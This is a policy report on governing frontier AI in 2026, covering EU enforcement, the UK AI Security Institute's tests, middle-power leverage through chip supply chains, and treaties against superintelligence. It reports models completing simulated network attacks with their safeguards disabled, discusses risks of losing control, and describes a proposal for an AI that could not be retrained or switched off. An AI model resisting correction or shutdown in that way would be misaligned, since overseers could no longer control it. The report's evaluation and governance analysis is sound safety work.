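The strongest part of the objection in Brookings is that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management." It argues that Europe has become skilled at setting conditions for technology it cannot replace, and has mistaken that for control. The EU announced in February 2025 that it wanted €20 billion for AI gigafactories, its name for very large data centres. In July 2026 it opened a competition to build up to seven of them, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract at least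 €20 billion from private investors. Even the full €30 billion is a small fraction of what five American companies expect to spend in 2026 alone.

Yet Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. In Italy, for example, OpenAI got ChatGPT back online within about a month by giving users more information about their data and more ways to object to its use, even though Italy had no rival model to threaten it with.

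The evidence on frontier safety is newer and harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code and told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. They might have done much of this without the Code, since Anthropic had a safety framework two years before it existed and OpenAI probably could not have kept the Hugging Face attack secret. But when the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, it could make them answer further questions or face a fine, a power the Paris Call does not give Britain and Canada.

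The disagreement is partly about what "capability" means. Brookings is mainly concerned with the capacity to build and run AI, and Europe does need more of that if it wants to withstand another cut-off. To enforce safety rules, though, the Commission mostly needs model testers and secure facilities for them to work in. A hundred more evaluators at €200,000 a year each would cost €20 million a year, or 0.2% of the public money on offer for gigafactories. Hiring them might be difficult, since the companies they would inspect can pay much more. But it is far more achievable than building a European rival to OpenAI, and it would do more to help the Commission check whether a company's account of its own model is true.

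## What can the UK do with its testing institute and its diplomacy?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest team of its kind in the world, according to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, but no law entitles it to see any model. The European Commission, by contrast, has a legal right to examine frontier models but few people to test them. The British government hopes to use AISI's expertise to reach a global agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027.

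### What AISI has found

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023. It tests whether advanced models could help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack, whether they can manipulate people, and how well their safeguards work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and notes that the institute has attracted very good technical staff even though private companies pay more.

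AISI's most detailed public results concern hacking. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack combines dozens, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It was the first model to complete all 32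 steps, though it averaged 22 across its attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range follows many good defensive practices and, unlike earlier ones, has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI tried them.

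| Cyber range | Results published | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
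| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but luck can't explain the results on Zero Energy, where one model always failed and two always succeeded.

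The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user might not be able to get the same results.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, rating its cyber capability "Critical". AISI published its results on 1 December. The test gave the British government an early warning and supported OpenAI's assessment, but AISI had no power to delay the launch.

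### Who decides whether AISI sees a model

In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos, which they attribute to trust in its work. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Companies that cooperate get skilled outside testers to look for flaws before attackers find them. But a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes, and the US government can also make it stop.

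Both weaknesses became obvious in 2026. In June, the American export order cut off all foreign users, including AISI, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although similar American organisations had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep their next models from AISI as well.

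In October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If that is right, AISI had probably lost access because of the White House, not because Anthropic no longer wanted the testing. Until then, the loss of access had looked like a decision by the companies. By 10 November AISI was again testing an unreleased OpenAI model.

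The reversal is encouraging for Britain, since somebody in Washington evidently decided that British testing was worth having. But American officials are still not obliged to let AISI in, even though its expertise gives them a reason to.

### From safety to security

The government renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. Rachovitsa sees the new name as part of a wider move towards American priorities. She points out that AISI removed references to "societal impacts" and unequal outcomes from its public materials, and that the then technology secretary questioned whether its staff should study bias or freedom of expression. Britain and the United States also proposed renaming the international network of institutes. The other members refused at first, but the network later dropped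 "safety" too.

She argues that AISI now deals only with security, which she defines as protecting AI from malicious actors and other outside threats. This is a fair criticism of its narrower work on discrimination and other social harms, but it does not fit what AISI did in 2026. On 29 November, its directors wrote to the prime minister to warn about loss of control, which requires no malicious actor (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They thought it possible, though highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026,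 *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

AISI therefore seems to have lost little of its work on extreme risks when its name changed. The change may have done more harm to its reputation. A government in Africa or Latin America that worries mainly about biased algorithms might reasonably think that Britain dropped the issue to please Washington. However, Rachovitsa notes that Britain helped lead the network's second and third joint tests, which the United States skipped.

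### Kendall's middle powers and Burnham's taskforce

On 28 April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's tests of Mythos, and promised that Britain would publish best practice for evaluating models at the next meeting of the institutes, in July. But she also said this work should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

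Kendall was describing an addition to the American relationship, not an alternative to it. That is understandable, because the other countries wanted Britain's knowledge of an American model, which Britain had only because an American company had shared it.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July, less than three weeks after Washington lifted the June controls. He broke up the science and technology department and moved much of its work to an expanded business department. He also invited the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to attend Cabinet, and set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, runs the taskforce.

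In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence argue that the taskforce should focus on guaranteeing long-term access to advanced AI. They see AISI's technical skill as Britain's main bargaining asset and suggest using it to develop verification technology, which they compare to a speed camera, for a future slowdown agreement between the United States and China. They think supplying this technology could make Britain indispensable to any such deal.

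Verification would be useful to the US, China and everyone else, so it is one of the few areas where Britain's interest in access to American models and its interest in safety clearly coincide. The two interests can also conflict, because a government whose main aim is to keep that access has a strong reason not to regulate the companies that supply the models.

### The law that Britain keeps postponing

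Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. As of early December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers now want an international agreement before any dedicated British law.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also argued that British regulation could achieve little when frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business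 Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Members of Parliament had recently recommended a different course. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. According to the report, Britain lacks, among other things, legal powers to obtain models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on models that companies use internally, and any power to stop a dangerous model.

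Reynolds has a point about market size. Britain's population is less than a sixth of the EU's, so a company would lose much less by delaying a release in Britain. But the EU has already passed the kind of law he says no single country could pass. Its members acted together, which supports part of his argument, but OpenAI and Anthropic still sell their leading models there. A British law that copied the EU's testing duties would also add little to the companies' costs, since they could largely reuse the same evidence.

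A law giving AISI the right to test models on sale in Britain would help if a company lost interest in cooperating, but not if the White House forbade the company to cooperate. The company would then have to break American law, break British law or leave the British market, and it would almost certainly leave. If *The Telegraph*'s account of the autumn is correct, legal powers would not have solved AISI's most recent problem.

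Without a law, though, Britain is asking other countries to accept principles that it does not enforce itself. It signed the Paris Call, whose promise of strict compliance depends on standards set by national authorities, but it has set no binding standards for frontier developers. AISI's approach is also voluntary. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wanted to help develop good practice that could later become formal technical standards.

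The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules on cybersecurity, requiring essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would help Britain respond to attacks that use AI, but would not require developers to show that their models are safe.

### The plan for the G20

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and seek common global principles and standards (B.T., 2026, *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*). He presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). But the British government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

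The plan became clearer on 30 November, when Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said that reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November alone had exceeded the total for the previous six months. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out its four proposed guardrails:

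1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. The Foreign Office will set out its full priorities only after that summit, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government has put another £500 million into AI, but this covers cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing, so AISI's share is unclear.

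Chatham House argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the United States and China on board. The G20 includes both, along with the EU and the African Union. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. If Trump or Xi objects to a sentence, Britain will probably have to remove it or publish the text without his country's support.

The first two guardrails seem the easiest to include in a joint text, because Xi already calls for human control of AI, and the United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because the United States opposes anything that resembles global governance, and China would have to let outsiders examine companies it regards as strategically important.

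The fourth guardrail might cause the most trouble with Beijing, although it sounds the least controversial. Burnham told the MPs that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", which Chinese officials could interpret as a defence of American export controls. This aim is also hard to reconcile with openly downloadable models, which China promotes and which nobody can keep away from bad actors.

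Technical standards may be more promising than a declaration. If AISI's proposals became a recognised international standard, California's law would require large developers to explain how they took that standard into account, even if the White House took no interest. Setting the standard would take longer than Britain's one-year presidency, and experts from other countries would have to accept AISI's drafts.

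### Is Britain a bridge?

Coleman and Lawrence describe Britain as a bridge between the United States and Europe. Taylor (2026) reports in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI also keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China, though it has to act carefully as calls for regulation grow.

Britain tested Mythos when the European Commission could not, and it published enough about the test for other governments to understand the danger. Burnham has now offered AISI's expertise to other countries. A small state that wants to know whether a model could attack its power grid can learn more from AISI than from a diplomatic statement, without first building its own institute.

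The evidence of political influence is much weaker. In June, Britain sought an exemption from the American ban for itself and did not get one, so it could not have obtained one for the Europeans. Its closeness to Washington did not secure the Tech Prosperity Deal or prevent the problems with access in September. The best evidence of influence is the October reversal, but *The Telegraph* is the only source for it, and Britain regained access only for itself.

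It is also unclear who needs Britain to mediate. The EU negotiates directly with the White House and the AI companies, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel without a mediator. China took part in the Bletchley summit and later worked with Britain on the *International AI Safety Report*, so Britain can still bring Chinese experts into discussions, but Beijing knows how much AISI depends on American companies.

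This dependence could also make AISI more cautious about embarrassing the companies it tests. Its publication of alarming results about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is evidence against this. A harder test would come if AISI found a company's safeguards inadequate just before a profitable launch and the company disagreed.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can show it has value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. One way would be to test more of the models that anyone can download, many of which are Chinese. AISI needs nobody's permission to test these, and it could share its methods and most of its findings with any government it chose, including those that distrust Washington. The best of these models are some months behind the frontier, so AISI would still need American companies to show it what is coming next.

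## What leverage do middle powers have over frontier AI?

Britain's AISI relies on American companies for access to their models, but those companies rely on machines, mirrors, chemicals and memory chips made in other countries. A step in the AI supply chain is a chokepoint if so few firms or countries can perform it that they can block others. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea each hold at least one. A government could use its chokepoint to demand access to frontier models or to demand safer ones. Most published plans focus on access.

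### Why the chokepoints are hard to replace

The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan explains why nobody has copied them. A laser fires at tiny droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to 220,000°C, so they emit light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it must travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts. Developing EUV probably cost tens of billions of dollars, and engineers can learn some of the maintenance only by doing it. The Japanese company Canon has invested for years in a method that stamps circuits onto silicon, but has not found a stamp that lasts.

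Germany's Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors for the Dutch company ASML's machines. Each mirror has hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. According to a description quoted in Farrell (2026), *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, a single nanometre of tin debris would stop the mirrors working, so the machine has to blow hydrogen past them constantly. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. Germany could hardly use this chokepoint without Dutch cooperation, because if either country acted alone, it would shut down production in the other.

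Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on, and a large share of its silicon wafers. Changing supplier is slow and risky, though still easier than replacing ASML, because chipmakers adjust their whole process to a particular material and a trace of impurity can ruin a batch. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2026).

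South Korea's leverage comes from high-bandwidth memory. AI processors can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so manufacturers stack memory chips and place them beside the processor. Connecting the layers with very few defects is difficult, and the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply. But the American company Micron makes it too, so South Korea has less leverage than the Netherlands. Taiwan has more leverage than South Korea because its company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI processors. But Taiwan also relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion, so it is hard to imagine it refusing to supply American customers.

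Even a Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines would take effect slowly. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year. Suppose for illustration that chipmakers already had 300 in use. If ASML stopped deliveries for a year, chipmakers would have 300 machines at the end of the year instead of 370, or 19% fewer, and the chips already in data centres would keep working. Refusing to service the machines would have a faster effect, but most of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, which would suffer before any American AI company did.

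Europe could also withhold other exports. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) counts 67 products for which the United States gets more than 80% of its imports from the EU, including insulin, medical technology and machinery for making paper. It argues that Americans could not replace these quickly, so Europe could use them to deter economic pressure. However, import shares can overstate American dependence, because American factories make some of the same goods. Withholding insulin in a dispute over AI would also mainly hurt patients, which would be wrong and would lose Europe the support of other countries.

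### What the United States can do in return

American companies design the leading AI processors, run the largest cloud services and build most of the best models. The US government also guarantees the security of nearly every country that holds a chokepoint. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings. If Japan withheld photoresist, it could lose the processors for this flagship project.

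*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* lists likely American responses to a frontier AI project run by middle powers: sweeping tariffs, less intelligence sharing, a block on Nvidia chips and limits on access to AI coding tools. The June 2026 cut-off showed that Washington can also withdraw a model from foreign users in a single evening. A shortage of lithography machines would take much longer to affect an American data centre.

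The US government can control some goods made abroad. Its foreign direct product rule lets the Commerce Department require a licence for foreign products made with American technology or software. The government also claims authority over foreign products with more than a set share of American content, and for some lithography machines it has reduced that share to zero. ASML cannot easily escape either rule, because its EUV light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, it makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and it relies on chips designed with American software.

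Between 2022 and 2024, the Biden administration wanted the Dutch government to stop ASML selling deep ultraviolet machines to China. These machines are older technology than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines but can still make fairly advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales by its own equipment makers, partly to win Dutch support. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Netherlands introduced controls that June. Dylan, who previously led policy work at AISI, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the negotiations.

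The Dutch then let ASML continue shipping under licences that ran until January 2024. The company reportedly sent China 21 machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. American officials objected, and the Dutch government revoked licences for some of the most advanced models. The United States had meanwhile extended its own rules to slightly older ASML machines. The Netherlands adopted matching rules eleven months later, which at least returned the decisions to the Dutch government.

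The Dutch had gained some time and perhaps a concession, but none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay. They said the United States had held off using the foreign direct product rule, which one of them called a "pistol on the table", mainly because of President Biden's commitment to alliances.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it meets three conditions: the great power cannot easily replace what it supplies, a cut-off would hurt the great power more than the middle power, and the middle power could withstand retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands easily meets the first through ASML. It probably fails the second, because a cut-off would wreck its most valuable company, and as a small NATO member it would find the third very hard to meet.

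This is good evidence about one negotiation, but the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so it cannot show how Washington would have responded to such a threat. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* points out that the Dutch gave up billions of dollars in Chinese sales on the assumption that the United States was a reliable partner, an assumption that now looks shakier. The rift could therefore make the Dutch more willing to resist, but an American president who values alliances less also has less reason to be patient with them. *Koude oorlog rond ASML warmt op* (Kroeger, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, skipped a state visit to Qatar in early December 2026 to lobby in the United States against a law that would bar ASML from exporting to China. The trip suggests that the Dutch government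 was not confident of its leverage.

### One country in four possible futures

ASML's value to the Netherlands also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, build four scenarios by varying the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and cheap or openly available ones.

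In the scenario called Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, and the leading companies learn to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts access to the best systems. Judging by the names of the other three worlds, Tiered Access combines slow progress with a large premium, Transform or Die combines fast progress with a small one, and Adopt for Advantage combines slow progress with a small one.

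In Chokepoint World, every gain in AI capability would require more chips, so American companies would urgently need Dutch chipmaking machines. Dutch leverage would be most valuable in this scenario, but Washington would also be most tempted to override it. The Dutch would have to bargain early, because if AI progress were fast enough, a shortage of new machines might not affect American data centres until after the decisive models existed.

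Slow AI progress with a large premium on the best models would probably suit Dutch negotiators better. Washington would decide which allies got those models, but a delay in ASML's machine deliveries would still matter by the time it affected the supply of chips. The Netherlands could reasonably seek a long contract that exchanged reliable deliveries for reliable access to the models. Its leverage would decline gradually as the United States and China paid for alternatives to ASML.

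If AI progressed quickly but open models were nearly as capable as frontier ones, the Dutch government would have little reason to bargain for frontier access, since Dutch companies could use open models instead. Running AI would still require chips, and ASML would still have plenty of customers. But pressure on one American developer would do little for safety, since many others could build something almost as dangerous. Controls on the total supply of chips might help, though less so if open models had caught up by using algorithms that needed fewer chips.

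If AI progress is slow and frontier systems are only slightly more valuable than those just behind them, leverage over AI would be worth little. ASML would remain an excellent business, but the Netherlands would gain more from getting its hospitals and manufacturers to use AI well than from using ASML to threaten others.

The variables are not independent, as the Carnegie paper notes, and the world could move from one scenario to another. In late 2026 progress is fast, and the best open models are some months behind the frontier. A six-month lag is a larger gap in capability when models improve quickly, so the frontier premium could grow even if Chinese developers stayed the same number of months behind. The paper advises countries to look for leverage in the supply chain because such leverage helps in almost every future.

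A Dutch exercise with government officials and AI specialists had a less reassuring result. Clingendael's *Scenarios for the next three to five years* also used four quadrants, and added the availability of open models as a third dimension. Clingendael's *Plausible Tomorrow 3* describes one of the resulting futures, in which Europe loses capital and skilled workers and even ASML begins to falter. The Netherlands could therefore lose its chokepoint through general economic decline, even if no one invents a better machine.

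### Access or safety?

The first of Chatham House's four strategies is to specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have done. The think tank recommends concentrating investment in one or two areas, trading specialised abilities for guaranteed access to models, and screening foreign takeovers. It cites DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014, as a cautionary example. Britain would have far more influence over frontier AI today if one of the leading developers were still British-owned.

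Specialising gives a middle power access, but it would improve safety only if the government asked for safety measures in return, for example by making deliveries depend on outside testing. Governments have rarely done this.

Middle powers that align with one superpower can gain access to frontier AI more quickly, but they then find it harder to make safety demands. The United Arab Emirates offered capital and energy and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. But Chatham House warns that a junior partner may have to adopt the superpower's rules and values. Washington's partners would benefit if it became cautious about frontier AI, but they would have little influence over that choice.

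Pooling resources with other countries offers more for safety. Countries that share computing power, research and regulation can also share evaluators, and a company would find it harder to leave a market of twenty countries than a single country. Chatham House's main example is the EU, although it notes that most members still rely on American cloud services. But pooled resources can just as easily fund a joint frontier model, which would add another developer to the race.

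Hedging means combining American, Chinese and domestic technology so that a country can keep functioning if any one supplier cuts it off. Japan and Singapore have the technical staff to do this. Hedging protects access well, but it depends partly on open models, which nobody can recall if they turn out to be dangerous.

Writing for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson proposes a much more aggressive plan. He expects American companies to build superintelligence and the United States to then dominate the world economy. He therefore thinks middle powers should act while Washington still needs their help against China.

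In the first stage of Davidson's plan, middle powers support the United States and insist on the same commercial access to frontier models that American companies get, with comparable access for their armed forces. They host data centres, use American AI widely and buy shares in its developers, so that cutting them off becomes expensive. If the United States refuses, they must be ready to send their chips and equipment to China instead. Much later, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

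Access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. Davidson argues that AI creates value only when combined with factories, physical labour and expertise, most of which are outside the United States, and that competition between AI companies could keep prices down.

The second stage is a backup in case middle powers fall too far behind anyway. They would demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help anyone attack or subjugate them. The United States could still grow richer than everyone else, but it could not use its AI to conquer them.

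Davidson himself raises the objection that the guarantee would be binding only if Americans could not retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, which means permanently handing it military and political power. Other countries would also find the guarantee very difficult to verify. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at the same problem from the American side and includes a milder option, in which developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how their models should behave. That would be a useful signal, but a future government could rewrite the specifications.

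Neither stage does much about loss of control. The first is about access, and helping one side win could speed up the race. The second protects countries from the United States, but only if developers already know how to build a superintelligence that reliably keeps a promise. If they knew that, the main technical problem in AI safety would be close to solved. Davidson does say middle powers should first demand a pause or slowdown, and that stronger middle powers could press the United States and China for one. He also concedes that more powers could mean more competition, and that alerting governments to superintelligence might bring it sooner.

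Brookings argues that middle powers should not treat their positions in the supply chain "as instruments of pressure", because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It wants them instead to make mutual dependence more visible and build their own AI for hospitals, power grids and factories. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, and Brookings wants them to guarantee some of that to European, Japanese and Korean suppliers. These measures would make a cut-off less harmful but would hardly affect how OpenAI trains its models.

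Farrell argues more generally for restraint, because everyone becomes less secure when everyone tries to use chokepoints. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, adds that export controls aimed at particular rivals weaken the older international regimes, whose members agreed to control dangerous goods for shared security reasons. This matters to safety advocates because any agreement to limit frontier AI would probably need export controls that many countries accepted as legitimate.

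But a government that promises never to use its leverage may lose it. Leicht argues, contrary to Brookings, that middle powers should threaten to withhold or divert inputs such as ASML's machines if Washington tries to stop them from building their own frontier model. Others doubt that deals with American companies would help at all. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that relying on American frontier developers for European industry would only deepen Europe's dependence.

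Only a few passages in these plans deal directly with the danger of the models themselves. Leicht observes in *The Awareness Gap* that determined middle powers could use single links in the supply chain to slow AI progress, though he means countries that expect to lose from an AI-driven economy. A group of researchers has drafted a treaty based on a similar idea.

### A treaty without the superpowers

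*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A race between superpowers would then end in one of three ways: one side dominates everyone else, humanity loses control of AI, or a country that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader. Middle powers can neither win such a race nor stop it alone. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay it by withholding equipment, but the paper forecasts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years.

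Many middle powers might simply support one side and hope, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war. If a government put the chances of these at 60%, 80% and 80%, and treated them as independent, the wager would have about a 38% chance of success. Even if the wager succeeded, the country would have no recourse should its patron later ignore its sovereignty. Davidson's plan is meant to limit the risks of this strategy, while the treaty proposal rejects it altogether.

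They propose that middle powers agree to stop anyone, including a superpower, from developing superintelligence. The treaty would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so no government would have to antagonise the United States or China alone. They think a coalition of that size could exert real pressure.

The population requirement is the harder one for traditional Western allies to meet. The EU, the UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have well over a quarter of world output but less than a tenth of the world's people. The EU and India together would roughly meet both requirements. But EU foreign policy decisions need the agreement of all 27 member governments, and India did not sign even the voluntary texts of autumn 2026.

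Treaty members would start by restricting exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member went ahead with dangerous research, members would tighten these controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would link each step to a red line known in advance. In extreme cases, members could treat AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

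The hope is that the treaty would become more attractive as it grew, because each new member would enlarge the market inside it and shrink the one outside. Eventually a superpower might join to isolate its rival, which would then have to join too.

The most obvious problem is American pressure on individual members. Under the proposed treaty, all members would act at once, so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group. A critic in the online discussion of the proposal replied that Washington would instead make offers or threats to each government separately, which would make leaving early look attractive. One of the proposal's defenders called this a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members who defect. He added that this would work only if leaders truly believed that superintelligence threatened their countries'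 existence or, at best, their independence.

Heavy penalties for leaving an AI treaty would also discourage countries from joining, so keeping members in would depend more on how much they fear superintelligence. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty when they feared Russia more than mines. Similarly, a government under American pressure would stay in an AI treaty only if it feared superintelligence more than losing American protection, and no middle power's government has yet acted as though it does.

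The same critic said that if leaders in Washington or Beijing thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The defender called this concern reasonable and said it was why the treaty includes self-defence. He would be surprised if members never had to use any of the penalties. In the worse cases, he hoped sanctions would slow the superpowers down until middle powers could organise a military deterrent.

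That reply makes the plan more coherent but much more dangerous. War between a superpower and its challengers is one of the disasters the researchers want to prevent, and the treaty would give its members legal grounds to start one. Clear red lines might reduce the risk because every country would know what to avoid. But the UN Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. The coalition would also struggle to detect a breach inside another country's data centres. In earlier work, the researchers themselves judged nuclear threats an unreliable deterrent, because a nuclear power has no small step to take before a nuclear strike.

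### The agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States and China in charge, rather than middle powers, because they have most of the frontier developers. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

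The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others, including states with "specific leverage over AI development". New training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The ban is very strict, since it would start at a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for extra duties. People could still use existing models.

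To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. They would look for hidden data centres through company records, electricity use, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Countries that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

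Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the powers needed for enforcement might help authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will does not exist yet.

| | Middle-power treaty | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | States with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | The United States and China |
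| Decisions | All members act together when an outsider crosses a red line | A council that begins with the two powers |
| Limits on AI | Left to a separate verification scheme, such as MIRI's | No new training above 10^24 operations; limits on research |
| Pressure on outsiders | Trade limits, sanctions, isolation, and force in extreme cases | Export controls, sanctions, and disruption if needed |
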